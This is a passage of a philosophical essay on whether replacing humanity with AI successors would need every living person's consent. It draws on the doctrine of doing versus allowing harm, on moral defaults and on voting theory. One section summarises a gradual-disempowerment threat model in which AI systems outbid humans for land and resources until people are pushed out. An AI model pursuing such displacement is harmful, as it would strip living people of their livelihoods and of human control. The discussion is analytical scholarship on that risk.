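The claim about refusal also has some support. The philosopher Frances Kamm points out that a person whom others let die loses only the life he would have had with their help. Similarly, when replacement is refused, the voters who wanted it lose a future they could have had only if other people had given up their land, their descendants or their lives.

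Supporters of replacement might reply that they would also be actively creating a great deal of happiness, and that this should count for more than merely allowing happiness. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that doing good does not have the special significance that doing harm has (cited in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). The happiness would still count, but actively producing it would give it no extra weight against the harm.

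The weakest step in the argument is the claim that replacement harms everyone alive. Without that claim, the argument shows only that replacement needs the consent of the people it would harm, and who those people are depends on how the replacement is carried out.

### Whom each method would harm

A plan to kill everyone is the simplest case. Each objector is like the man on the narrow road, and the others' agreement does not make it permissible to drive over him. Since the plan would kill every objector, it needs everyone's consent, as the one-sided rule requires.

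Compulsory sterilisation also does harm, but it need not harm everyone. Suppose 400 people in a village of 1,000 could still have children, 390 of them freely decided not to, and the authorities sterilised the other ten by force. Under the doctrine, this is wrong because it harms the ten. If they also agreed to have no children, the plan would harm nobody's body, even if many of the other 600 villagers objected. The one-sided rule gives all 1,000 a veto, including people in their eighties whom no one intends to sterilise. A sterilising virus that infected the whole village would be different, because it would intrude on everyone.

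Whether diverting resources counts as doing harm depends on who owns them. Taking farmland from the people who live on it is like driving away Victor's car. Woollard says in a note that unclaimed natural resources count as the victim's if she is obviously using them and as the agent's if she is not. A company that drained the stream a village drinks from would therefore harm the villagers, even if nobody had ever held title to the water. Covering an empty desert with solar panels would not be doing harm, however much some people disliked the purpose.

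People can also lose what they need without anyone seizing it. Suppose AI minds become rich enough to outbid humans for grain. A farmer who sells to them is selling her own property, so on Woollard's account she merely allows the people who can no longer afford food to starve. She may still act very wrongly, since Woollard thinks we must sacrifice a lot to help people in immediate emergencies, but her wrong would be failing to help them, not harming them without their consent. A sufficiently unequal market could therefore end humanity with few acts that count as doing harm under the doctrine, and the doctrine would then give an objector much less than a veto.

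People who freely choose not to have children do no harm to anyone who wants humanity to continue. Knutsson (2022), discussing human extinction without successors, notes that one person's decision not to have children might seem obviously permissible, though childlessness on the scale needed for extinction might seem unrealistic. Woollard's account explains why scale makes no difference to the doctrine. Requiring a woman to bear a child so that other people can have a human future would put her body at their use, and she needs protection from such demands if her body is to belong to her.

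Frowe supports the distinction between killing and letting die by comparing what people may do in self-defence against someone who is going to kill them with what they may do against someone who is going to let them die. The same test distinguishes replacement by forced sterilisation from replacement by voluntary childlessness. A woman may fight off officials who have come to sterilise her, but she may not use force against neighbours who decline to have children, even if their decision means that humanity will end.

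A joint plan for childlessness might still include some harmful acts. If a fertility clinic closed because its staff no longer wanted to work there, they would only be withdrawing their help. If they destroyed the frozen embryos a patient had stored with them, they would be taking something of hers. She would have a complaint that the others could not waive for her, but it would concern her embryos and not the general decline in births.

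Some people may feel that voluntary extinction harms the human species. Woollard discusses the comparable case of a rare and beautiful tree. Most people think that destroying such a tree is harder to justify than letting it die, although a tree owns nothing and cannot consent. But it is permissible to destroy one rare tree to save several others, though not to kill one person to save several. The tree's destruction is bad, but the tree has no authority over itself that anyone could infringe. If the species is like the tree, its loss gives everyone a reason to vote against replacement but does not give any one person the authority to forbid it.

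Replacement might also already be under way when people decide about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. If she stays silent, she allows her earlier act to become a killing. The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests that this falls somewhere between doing and allowing harm. She must warn her victim even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. Yet if an unconscious person is blocking the only road, she may not drive over him to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A company that had set displacement in motion would therefore have a stronger duty than a bystander to stop it, but there would still be limits on what it could do to stop it.

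### Does the distinction matter?

James Rachels argues against the doctrine by comparing two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Foot replies that Jones had a duty to save the boy and no excuse for neglecting it. Two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one kind is much harder to justify. Quinn illustrates this with break-ins. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter someone's home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Shelly Kagan, who rejects the doctrine, also doubts that Rachels's inference works, because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases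 may make a difference in another.

Jonathan Bennett raises a deeper objection. He tries to establish exactly what the distinction is, then asks whether anything of that kind could matter morally. In *Negation and Abstention*, he describes two cases involving a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In Push, a man shoves the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and the man does not move a nearby rock into its path. Bennett uses a square to represent all the ways the man could move at that moment. In Push, the movements that lead to the crash fill only a tiny part of the square, because only a fairly specific shove will start the vehicle. In Stayback, they fill almost all of it, because the vehicle would still crash if the man sang, walked off or made a daisy chain.

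Roughly, a person makes something happen if most of the other ways he could have moved would have prevented it, and allows it if most of them would not have. Bennett thinks this difference in proportions obviously has no basic moral significance. He suggests elsewhere that it can seem to matter because harms we do are usually easier to avoid than harms we allow. When they are equally hard to avoid, the moral difference disappears.

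Under Bennett's test, whether people make replacement happen or allow it could depend on the circumstances. If replacement required a deliberate and elaborate plan, few of the ways people could behave would bring it about, so those who carried out the plan would make it happen. But if commercial development was already displacing people and only a few difficult measures could stop it, nearly everything people might do would lead to replacement, so they would be allowing it. For Bennett, what matters is how hard those measures would be to take.

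Howard-Snyder's counterexample to Bennett's test seems especially relevant to competing companies. An assassin shoots Victor while a second assassin stands by, ready to shoot Victor if the first one hesitates. Most other ways the first assassin could have behaved would also have led to Victor's death, so by Bennett's test he merely allows it. But he has plainly killed Victor. A company that displaced people and then pointed out that its rivals would have done the same would be in much the same position as the first assassin.

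Woollard accepts that Bennett's proportions might describe part of the distinction but denies that they are morally trivial. If I must not push a boulder, I can still do almost anything else with my body, but if I must stop one, I have to do one of a few particular things for someone else's benefit. The proportion of the square still open to me roughly measures how far my body is still mine to use. This seems a good answer to Bennett, though it works only for people who already think freedom over one's own body matters a great deal.

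Kagan (1989), in *The limits of morality*, argues that no coherent constraint against doing harm can be defended. Part of his case is against two tests that distinguish doing harm from allowing it by what would have happened otherwise. On the first, someone does harm if the harm would not have occurred had he never existed. This test gives the wrong result when a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. The king only lets his brother die, but the test implies that he kills him, because the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well had the king never existed. On the second test, someone does harm if the harm would not have occurred had he reacted differently. This turns every case of allowing harm into a case of doing it, since even a swimmer whom I leave to drown would have lived if I had reacted differently.

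On Woollard's account, whether someone does or allows harm depends on the sequence that leads to the harm and on whose property was involved. The account uses neither test, so this argument does not apply to it, but it does rely on a theory of what belongs to whom. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her later book, argues that her account also seems unable to cover some clear cases of doing harm.

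In *Précis of The limits of morality* (1991), Kagan describes his book as an attack on two beliefs: that morality can demand only limited sacrifices of us, and that some acts are wrong even when they would promote the overall good. Without those beliefs, an objector's refusal would have no special authority. If AI successors would be far happier than humans, people might have a duty to give way to them. But Kagan's view would not support the mirror-image rule either. Votes would matter only as evidence about which outcome was better, or because people would suffer if others ignored their wishes.

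*Shouldn't it matter to the victim* argues that the difference between doing and allowing harm is not important to potential victims in the right way. Suppose the six people in Rescue II did not know in advance which of them would be on the road. Each would have a five in six chance of drowning if the jeep stopped and a one in six chance of being run over and killed if it did not, so all six would have reason to want the driver to go on.

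Quinn could reply that people care about having a say over their bodies as well as about staying alive. They do, but a person might reasonably give up some of that say for a much better chance of survival. The objection is less damaging to the one-sided rule than to the doctrine in general, because the voters in a choice about replacement know who they are and what they want. Someone who refuses to be sterilised has not agreed to it, even if they would have accepted a bargain allowing it before they knew these things.

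### Shiller and the future

Shiller considers using the doctrine to separate the duty not to harm future generations from the duty to benefit them. At first sight, people who enrich themselves at the future's expense produce worse lives, while people who decline to make sacrifices merely allow lives to be worse than they could have been. Shiller rejects this approach, partly because he thinks the doctrine gets its plausibility from its overlap with the distinction between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. Foot's example of the deadly fumes counts against this explanation. She contrasts such killings with a case in which doctors give five patients a scarce drug that another patient would have needed in full. Nobody intends a death in either case, yet releasing the fumes seems wrong and sharing out the drug does not.

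Shiller also argues, more convincingly, that our choice may leave no particular future person for us to harm or benefit. Treating history as already on a course that only an intervention can change also helps little when the future depends so heavily on what we choose.

But a defender of the one-sided rule does not need to separate those two duties, because she is comparing harm to people now alive with benefits to beings who might live later. Even if there is as much reason to raise future well-being as to avoid lowering it, neither reason shows that anyone may sterilise an unwilling person. Shiller's disclaimer about force also supports this. His argument bears more on the claim that refusal merely allows a loss. If he is right, that loss might be as serious as a ruined climate, and the defender could not dismiss it simply because nobody had done harm. A further question is whether minds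 that nobody ever creates could be victims.

Refusal would also, in a sense, involve doing harm. If humanity continues, people will go on driving, building and having children, and some of their acts will start sequences of events that kill people centuries later. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the doctrine therefore leads to paralysis, because if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should be as passive as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk of harm. An ordinary car journey may change who is born and so contribute to some distant murder, but as far as we can tell, it does not make anyone more likely to be murdered. This reply seems to answer the objection to ordinary life under refusal, but it would not defend a plan of replacement that foreseeably put living people in danger.

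### A ban on building successors

Refusal may also require force. Suppose a group of engineers wants to build AI successors on an island it owns, with its own money and equipment. Humanity has voted for refusal, and the government sends soldiers to destroy the machines. The engineers lose their property and their life's work. The soldiers clearly do this harm rather than merely allow it, and the same is true of anyone who enforces a ban on building successors.

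A government could hinder the engineers in gentler ways, and cases of blocked and withdrawn aid help to show which of these do harm and which allow it. Foot thinks that turning off a respirator might be called killing but seems morally the same as allowing someone to die. She takes a similar view of Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a sick man kept alive by a connection to another person's body. She thinks the other person may disconnect himself, because he does not start the fatal sequence and only stops preventing it. Similarly, a power company that stopped supplying the island would be withdrawing its own support, provided it had not promised to continue.

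Jeff McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, gives an account of when removing aid counts as killing. In one case, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give 10 per cent of his income to a poor village. He telephones to stop the payment. Villagers will die as a result, but he has only declined to save them. In another case, a wealthy man chases a thief and recovers his wallet, although the thief needed the money for an operation. He too merely allows the harm. Taxpayers who cancelled a grant to the engineers, or recovered computers that the engineers had stolen, would likewise only be allowing harm.

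McMahan contrasts such cases with one in which a person leaps from a burning building, a firefighter places a net underneath, and the person's enemy pulls the net away. The enemy kills the person, although he only removed a barrier. If the firefighter had moved his own net to catch five other people, he would merely have allowed the first person to die. On McMahan's account, it matters whether the agent provided the aid, whether the aid was already working, and whether it needed anything more from the agent.

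The soldiers on the island did not provide the machines, so they resemble the enemy more than the firefighter. Suppose the successors would have cured a disease, and patients die because of the raid. McMahan's account suggests that the soldiers also do harm to the patients. Foot would more likely say that the raid only enables the disease to run its course, since she counts removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, and thinks it worse than merely allowing harm if the person who interferes does not own the resources. These accounts differ about the patients, but none implies that destroying the engineers' own property merely allows harm.

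The simple version of the argument has a serious problem. If every serious harm needed the consent of those who suffer it, a ban would need the agreement of every engineer. Replacement and an enforced refusal would then both require unanimity, so the rule would no longer be one-sided.

The best reply is that people may use force to stop others from doing harm. The police do not need an attacker's consent to pull him off his victim, and owning a machine does not give someone the right to use it against other people. If the island's machines would kill people or take their farmland, the soldiers can justify the raid as a defence of those people. Enforcing the ban is still something the soldiers do, but the people they stop then have no right to continue what it prevents.

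That reply depends on what the successors would do. If they would live quietly on the island and take nothing from anyone, there is no attack to stop, and the raid would need some other justification. People could refuse replacement without the raid, because humanity would continue anyway. A project with, say, a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone is a harder case. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, and most of the people at risk would not have agreed to it. The case for a ban would be very strong, though it would rest on the size of the danger as well as on the lack of consent.

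If humanity were being replaced through voluntary childlessness, a government could enforce refusal only by compelling people to have children. That would gravely harm people's bodies, whereas replacement would not harm them. The doctrine would then favour the people who wanted humanity to end, or at least their freedom to remain childless, even if only a handful of them objected to compulsion and everyone else voted for it.

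### How much benefit would justify the harm?

Even where replacement plainly does harm, most versions of the doctrine do not make the objector's claim absolute. Foot cites Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. Woollard thinks that strong enough considerations can override a person's authority over his body and property, but that this authority must keep some force even in emergencies. Bob may not push the boulder onto Victor to save his own life. The constraint should also keep some force when the choice is between one death and more than one. If it vanished whenever something important was at stake, Victor would have no real authority over his body.

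McMahan doubts that the constraint against doing harm can be very strong. He considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. If we let them die, one more life is lost, along with all the good it would have contained. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the way someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than that. If he is right, benefits could justify a harm without being enormously greater than it.

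A threshold also makes the number of objectors matter. Suppose benefits justify a harm only if they are at least a thousand times as large, and forcibly sterilising one person counts as one unit of harm. The benefits of replacement would then need to reach 1,000 units if one person objected and was sterilised, and four trillion if four billion people were. The one-sided rule treats the two cases identically. With a threshold, a civilisation of happy AI minds lasting a million years might well outweigh the claim of one objector, if its happiness counted at all, while the claims of four billion could still prevail.

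A defender could reply that only some benefits can override the constraint. In Anscombe's example, people destroy a house to prevent a disaster, and nobody thinks they could destroy it just to make the neighbourhood more cheerful. If the constraint gives way only to prevent serious harm, extra happiness for new beings would not justify sterilising even one unwilling person. This view is attractive and would make each objector's veto fairly secure while humanity was in no great danger. But if a plague would kill billions unless people accepted some form of replacement, the veto could still be overridden.

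A defender of a veto that no benefit could override would have to hold that some harms are never permissible. Foot mentions this position, giving torture and the deliberate killing of the innocent as examples. It would rule out killing a single objector, whatever the successors were like. It would have to cover much more than torture and killing to rule out taking her farmland, and no version of it would let her forbid her neighbours to remain childless.

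## Which outcome counts as the default

It can seem obvious that humanity should continue if people disagree, because humans are already here. Whoever writes a voting rule can choose its default, but people also talk as if one outcome were the default before anybody wrote a rule. They may mean any of three things:

- the present state, which is how things are now: humans exist, and AI minds have not taken their place
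- the present course, which is what will happen if nobody intervenes
- inaction, which is whatever follows if the body that has to decide does nothing

A century ago, the difference would not have mattered. If a parliament did nothing, humans would still have gone on existing unless some disaster struck. The difference matters once somebody can build successors to humans.

### Three companies and an assembly

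Suppose three companies are building AI successors that, unless somebody stops them, will take over within fifty years the land and energy that humans need. A world assembly meets to decide what to do. The default could be the present state, in which eight billion people are alive and the successors are unfinished. It could also be the present course, which leads to replacement, or whatever would happen if the assembly did nothing. In that last case, humans would be replaced if nobody else stepped in, but humanity would continue if several governments shut the companies down on their own.

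Now suppose the assembly may act only if every member agrees. One member welcomes the successors and votes against a ban, and no government steps in. The companies carry on, and humanity ends even though all the other members wanted to save it. "No action without unanimity" sounds like a safeguard for humanity, but in effect it requires unanimity to refuse replacement and not to allow it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts a group's inability to come together and choose goals as one way of losing control, and an assembly that needed unanimity to act would be in that position most of the time.

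A defender of the one-sided rule can avoid this by naming the outcome in the rule, so that humanity continues unless every living person agrees otherwise, whatever the companies have already begun. But if the members disagree, officials will have to stop the companies. A ban is an action against the engineers, so the defender can no longer say that her rule just leaves things alone.

She could say instead that it protects the present state. But the present state includes three companies with factories, staff and customers, and a ban would close them. Humanity's survival surely matters more than the companies do, but that is a judgement about importance, and it would be just as true if the companies had been there first.

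### Moral inertia

The present course might still have some moral weight. In *Moral inertia*, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio (2008) argues that ordinary morality includes a pressure not to intervene when intervening would divert a threat or a benefit from one group of people to another.

*Natural Agents and Status-Quo Bias* (2011), a critical blog post, describes two of Sartorio's cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill someone else. Sartorio thinks you may not switch it, although the result would be no worse. In the other, the trolley is heading for five people, with three on one side track and one on another. Sartorio thinks you may do nothing or switch to the track with one person, but may not switch to the track with three, even though fewer people would die than if you did nothing.

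Replacement looks rather like a deflection, because it would take land, energy and raw materials that support people now, and could support their descendants, and divert them to AI minds. If moral inertia exists, supporters of replacement need a stronger reason to divert these resources than opponents need to leave them where they are.

Shiller doubts that the idea of a default outcome can explain why people must not make the future worse but need not make it better. He grants that this explanation may make sense when we can tell where history is heading independently of our actions. But if the future depends closely on which action we choose, there may be no good way to say what its course was before we chose.

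His objection is especially strong when all eight billion people alive vote on replacement, because what would happen without the vote is also up to them. By contrast, a trolley is already on its way when the bystander arrives, and an asteroid would follow its path whatever anybody decided. A small assembly can at least treat other people's behaviour as given.

A defender might reply that some forecasts are still reliable. What people do this year will affect which children are born in 2060, but it will hardly affect whether any are born. This reply is fair as long as nobody can replace humanity. But nobody needs a rule about replacement until companies can do it, and then whether people exist in 2160 may also depend on what we choose.

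It is also unclear whose behaviour belongs to the present course. *Natural Agents and Status-Quo Bias* describes someone whose habit of pulling switches is so strong that holding back would take effort. If one person will die either way, it seems absurd to require that effort. Sartorio could treat the habit as part of the natural circumstances, so that pulling the switch counts as letting things take their course. But a person's deliberation seems to be part of nature too. If deliberation also counts, whatever she decides was going to happen anyway, and moral inertia no longer rules anything out.

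In the post's next example, a stranger is about to pull the switch, and a bystander must choose whether to tackle him to keep the trolley on its course or stand aside because the stranger is part of that course. The same question arises about the three companies. Moral inertia counts against stopping them if their work is part of the present course, but in favour of stopping them if they are interfering with it. We can't use the principle to decide which description is right, because we have to know that before we can apply it.

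Even if everyone agreed on what the present course is, Sartorio's idea of moral inertia would not support a veto. She allows a bystander to turn the trolley away from five people and towards one, and that one person's protest does not change this. At most, her view implies that replacement needs a better justification than refusal does.

### Replacement that nobody decides on

In the example of the three companies, somebody intends to build successors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence without any such plan or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

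They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work and the thinking. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she can pay them because her own work is useful to someone.

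If AI systems do human work better and more cheaply, companies will be under pressure to use them. A firm that keeps human managers may make slower and worse decisions than its rivals and lose customers. Wages then stop being most people's source of income. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

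Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Only the second comes close to replacement, and the researchers think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

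Some steps in the mechanism they describe are much more certain than others. Competition already pushes firms to automate. It is less clear that people who still had votes and property would fail to get enough of a rapidly growing economy to live on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress in 2026 has given little reason to expect an interruption, but the political steps would remain uncertain even if progress never slowed.

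The mere possibility that humanity could be replaced without anyone proposing it is a problem for the one-sided rule, which only lets people block proposals. A firm that dismisses its accountants to save money, for example, is not proposing to replace humanity, so eight billion people could each hold a veto and never have an occasion to use it.

A defender could extend the veto to every decision that contributes to replacement, but then one person could stop any firm from automating a job, which hardly anyone would want. A more workable version would require someone to track how much influence humans were losing and step in before it was too late. Kulveit and colleagues call for efforts to estimate how disempowered humans have become and to protect their influence, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In such a world, people will have to keep working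 to make refusal the default.

### Each generation replaces the last

Some people who oppose delaying AI argue that some kind of replacement will happen anyway. Almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years, and people who do not yet exist will be running the world. Much of what today's people value will disappear with them. AI minds would also be newcomers taking over from the dead, so from an impartial point of view they would not obviously be much worse than another generation of humans. People who argue this way can still agree that killing everyone now alive would be terrible.

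If they are right, refusal has a weaker claim to be the default. Neither replacement nor refusal would preserve the present state if that means the people alive today. A defender of the one-sided rule has to mean that refusal preserves humanity as a group, even though its members change. This is an ordinary idea, since a football club can be the same club after all its players have retired. If the club disbanded and a better team took over its ground, the spectators might see better football, but the club would have ended.

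The club example shows a difference but doesn't show that it matters. It matters to many people because their descendants will succeed them. Parents raise the next generation, pass on their languages, stories and possessions, and know some of the people who will outlive them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* makes the related point that most people want their children to inherit the future. Human children also tend to share more of their parents' values than an AI system might, though it is hard to say how much more, since AI systems learn from human writing.

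Ordinary succession also does not end anyone's chance of having descendants. When a woman of ninety dies, her grandchildren and her neighbours' grandchildren can still have children. Replacement would end that chance for everyone, including the people who cared about it most. In ordinary life, some families die out and many people never have children, but other families can still continue.

Someone who thinks of AI minds as our children will not accept this contrast. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Moravec, who called future machines our progeny and "mind children". Under replacement, people who share his view would have the kind of descendants they want, but a couple who want a human daughter would not, even if other people regarded the machines as family.

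The argument from generations therefore does not show that replacement is just more of what already happens. But the difference it leaves out does not give every objector a veto. If a woman's neighbours all freely decide not to have children, her own children may find no partners, and she may never have grandchildren. Even so, parents in ordinary life are not entitled to have other people's children start families with theirs.

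### How two proposals set the default

Nobody has put replacement itself to a vote. Two recent proposals about superintelligence do, however, have to settle what happens when people disagree.

The first is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in".

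The second is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

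| Proposal | What stays in force | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided unanimity rule | Humanity continues | The agreement of every living person |
| 2025 statement | Nobody may develop superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| 2026 bill: the ban | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence | No stated condition; Congress would have to change the law |
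| 2026 bill: the pause | Development of advanced AI stops | A new federal regulator with clear rules and a review process |

Both proposals concern building superintelligence, which is a separate question from replacing humanity. People might build superintelligence and keep it under control, so that humanity continues. They might also be replaced without it, by large numbers of AI systems that were merely cheaper than human workers. A ban on superintelligence therefore has drawbacks that a refusal of replacement need not have. More than 60 million people die every year, and if superintelligent systems would find cures much sooner, delay would harm some people now alive. Refusing replacement would not stop anyone from using AI in medicine.

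Neither proposal requires unanimity. "Broad" consensus and "strong" support allow for some dissent, so one scientist or voter could not keep the prohibition in place alone. The bill sets no condition for lifting its ban, but a later Congress could repeal it without asking every American, let alone everyone in the world. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as saying that people throughout the world must determine humanity's future. The bill provides for international agreements rather than a world vote.

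Both proposals would change the default from building to not building. A poll that the institute published with its statement found that only 5 per cent of Americans supported what Hardin calls the "current status quo of unregulated development". Under that status quo, companies may keep building more powerful AI unless Congress acts, so those who want a ban have to win the votes. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

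Even people who signed the statement describe it differently. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause campaigners had sought in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He thinks it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that could cause human extinction. The prohibition takes much less away from people if they were never entitled to build superintelligence without showing that it was safe than if they are entitled to build it unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Russell's description is more natural for anyone who thinks of superintelligence as similar to a new medicine, which companies may not sell until they have tested it.

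### Choosing a default for moral reasons

Where things stand or are heading does not settle what the default should be. A burning house will burn down unless somebody intervenes, but that is no reason to let it burn. The economist James Buchanan defended starting from the status quo because it is where people are, but that does not determine which outcome they should protect once they disagree about leaving it.

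*The Memetics of AI Successionism* criticises arguments for replacement that make a similar mistake. They assume that because some form of succession might one day be desirable, whatever form happens if we don't prevent it will be good. The post also quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. No voting rule could prevent replacement if it were inevitable, but if it is only likely, opponents have a reason to act early.

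We know that living people have claims over their bodies and need land and food, whatever their successors would be like. An opponent of delay might say that if we do not know whether AI minds would have better or worse values than ours, we have no more reason to make delay the default than to make haste the default. This seems right about the values of AI minds, but it leaves out what we know about living people.

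Henning (2025), in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*, tries to justify the default morally, which Sartorio deliberately does not attempt. He begins with an example of ordinary rationality, in which Joel is about to receive one of several identical 100-dollar bills, chosen at random, and asks for one of them to be replaced. The request is irrational because thinking about alternatives takes effort and none of the other bills is better. Henning concludes that changing what was going to happen is rational only if it makes a better outcome more likely at the expense of a worse one.

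He then adds the moral premise that an act is normally wrong if it makes sense only on the assumption that one person's life matters less than another's. Diverting a trolley from one person to another would be an improvement only if the second person's life mattered less, and she can reasonably reject that, so the bystander must leave the trolley alone. This reasoning seems to apply to a replacement that would kill living people. Shiller's case for replacement depends on artificial lives being better than human ones, and the people who would die could refuse to accept that as a reason for killing them.

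Henning also explains when a vote is appropriate. Suppose two people are drowning and a lifeboat has room for only one. If the captain does nothing, both will die, so both have reason to want a decision, and Henning thinks they should share the power to make it. In the trolley case, the person on the side track has no reason to want a decision. Henning leans towards thinking this is true even if five people are on the main track. If no decision is called for, he says, a majority is not entitled to make one.

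This is about as close as an argument from the default comes to supporting the one-sided rule. If humanity can continue, someone who would lose her life through replacement can deny that there is any need to vote. If a virus is about to end humanity anyway, the situation is more like the lifeboat, and a majority might be entitled to choose successors rather than have none. But many philosophers think that saving five people is better than saving one, and Henning admits that if they are right, his principles would allow the bystander to turn the trolley. A large enough benefit might likewise justify overriding an objector.

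Henning takes the default to be whatever is likely to happen if nobody makes a further decision. The default can include activity, so if a person could divert a trolley only by holding his breath for 35 seconds, breathing normally would be the default. It can also result from wrongdoing, so a villain who has sent a trolley towards one person is not permitted to save her later by diverting it onto someone else. On this account, if companies had begun to displace humanity, replacement would have become the default.

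That would not protect the companies if they were going to kill people. Henning thinks a bystander who can turn a trolley onto an empty track must do so. Stopping the companies looks much the same, provided that AI minds who never exist don't count as being on that track. It makes no difference here that killing was the default, because it would be wrong either to start the killing or to fail to stop it.

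Medicine offers a better model, because hospitals choose their defaults for moral reasons. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim whose wishes nobody knows, but not on a patient who refuses, even if she will die without surgery. To choose the right default, they consider what each patient has a claim to and would probably want, not only the patient's condition.

A defender of the one-sided rule can choose a default in the same way. Under this default, no one may take away a person's life, fertility or means of living without that person's consent, even if successors are already under construction. The default does not depend on a forecast, and it requires people to intervene if companies are already displacing others by force. It is narrower than a default that requires humanity to continue, because it leaves people free not to have children.

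## What a one-sided unanimity rule does to voters and options

A default that protects each person's life, fertility and means of living would rule out some methods of replacement and leave others open. The one-sided unanimity rule would let any one person stop replacement by any method. Scholars of voting have studied strict rules of this kind since the mid-twentieth century, usually for decisions about taxes or road repairs. Much of their work also applies to replacement, though some of it depends on assumptions that fit road repairs better.

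### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options. Each voter favours one option, favours the other or is indifferent, and the group's result is one of the options or a tie. May set four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every possible set of votes produces exactly one result, counting a tie as a result.
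- Anonymity: only the number of votes matters, so the result stays the same if two voters exchange ballots.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The word "independent" in his title means that a rule can break any one condition while meeting the other three. The one-sided unanimity rule breaks only neutrality. It always produces a result, that result does not depend on who cast which vote, and there is never a tie to break.

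Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, show how a milder rule fails in the same way. Suppose five voters can change an existing arrangement only by a two-thirds majority, which means four votes. Three want the change and two do not, so the arrangement stays. If all five switch sides, a neutral rule would switch the result too. But only two voters now want the change, so the arrangement stays again.

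Requiring unanimity for both options would restore neutrality but violate positive responsiveness. A vote of 60 to 40 would count as a tie, and it would still be a tie if one voter switched sides to make it 61 to 39.

May's theorem does not establish that a voting rule ought to be neutral. Criminal juries often need far more than a bare majority to convict, and most people accept this because they think punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Even Schwartzberg, whose book *Counting the Many* attacks supermajority rules, allows that such a bias may be justified for juries. The one-sided rule meets May's other three conditions, decisiveness, anonymity and responsiveness, so its defenders only have to explain why the two options should not be treated alike.

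### How often voters get their way

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which voting rule would give a person the best chance of getting her way if people had to choose the rule before they knew what they would be voting on. His answer was majority rule, and Taylor (1969) proved it mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

An example with three voters shows how the result works. Ruth and two others are each equally likely to favour replacement or refusal, and none of them influences the others. The votes can then fall in eight equally likely ways.

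| Ruth wants | The other two want | Cases | Majority rule | One-sided unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Both replacement | 1 | Ruth wins | Ruth wins |
| Replacement | One of each | 2 | Ruth wins | Ruth loses |
| Replacement | Both refusal | 1 | Ruth loses | Ruth loses |
| Refusal | Both replacement | 1 | Ruth loses | Ruth wins |
| Refusal | One of each | 2 | Ruth wins | Ruth wins |
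| Refusal | Both refusal | 1 | Ruth wins | Ruth wins |

Ruth gets the outcome she wants in six of the eight cases under majority rule and in five under one-sided unanimity. Majority rule satisfies the larger group on any vote, so no other rule can satisfy more people. Someone who has no idea which group she will be in therefore does best under majority rule.

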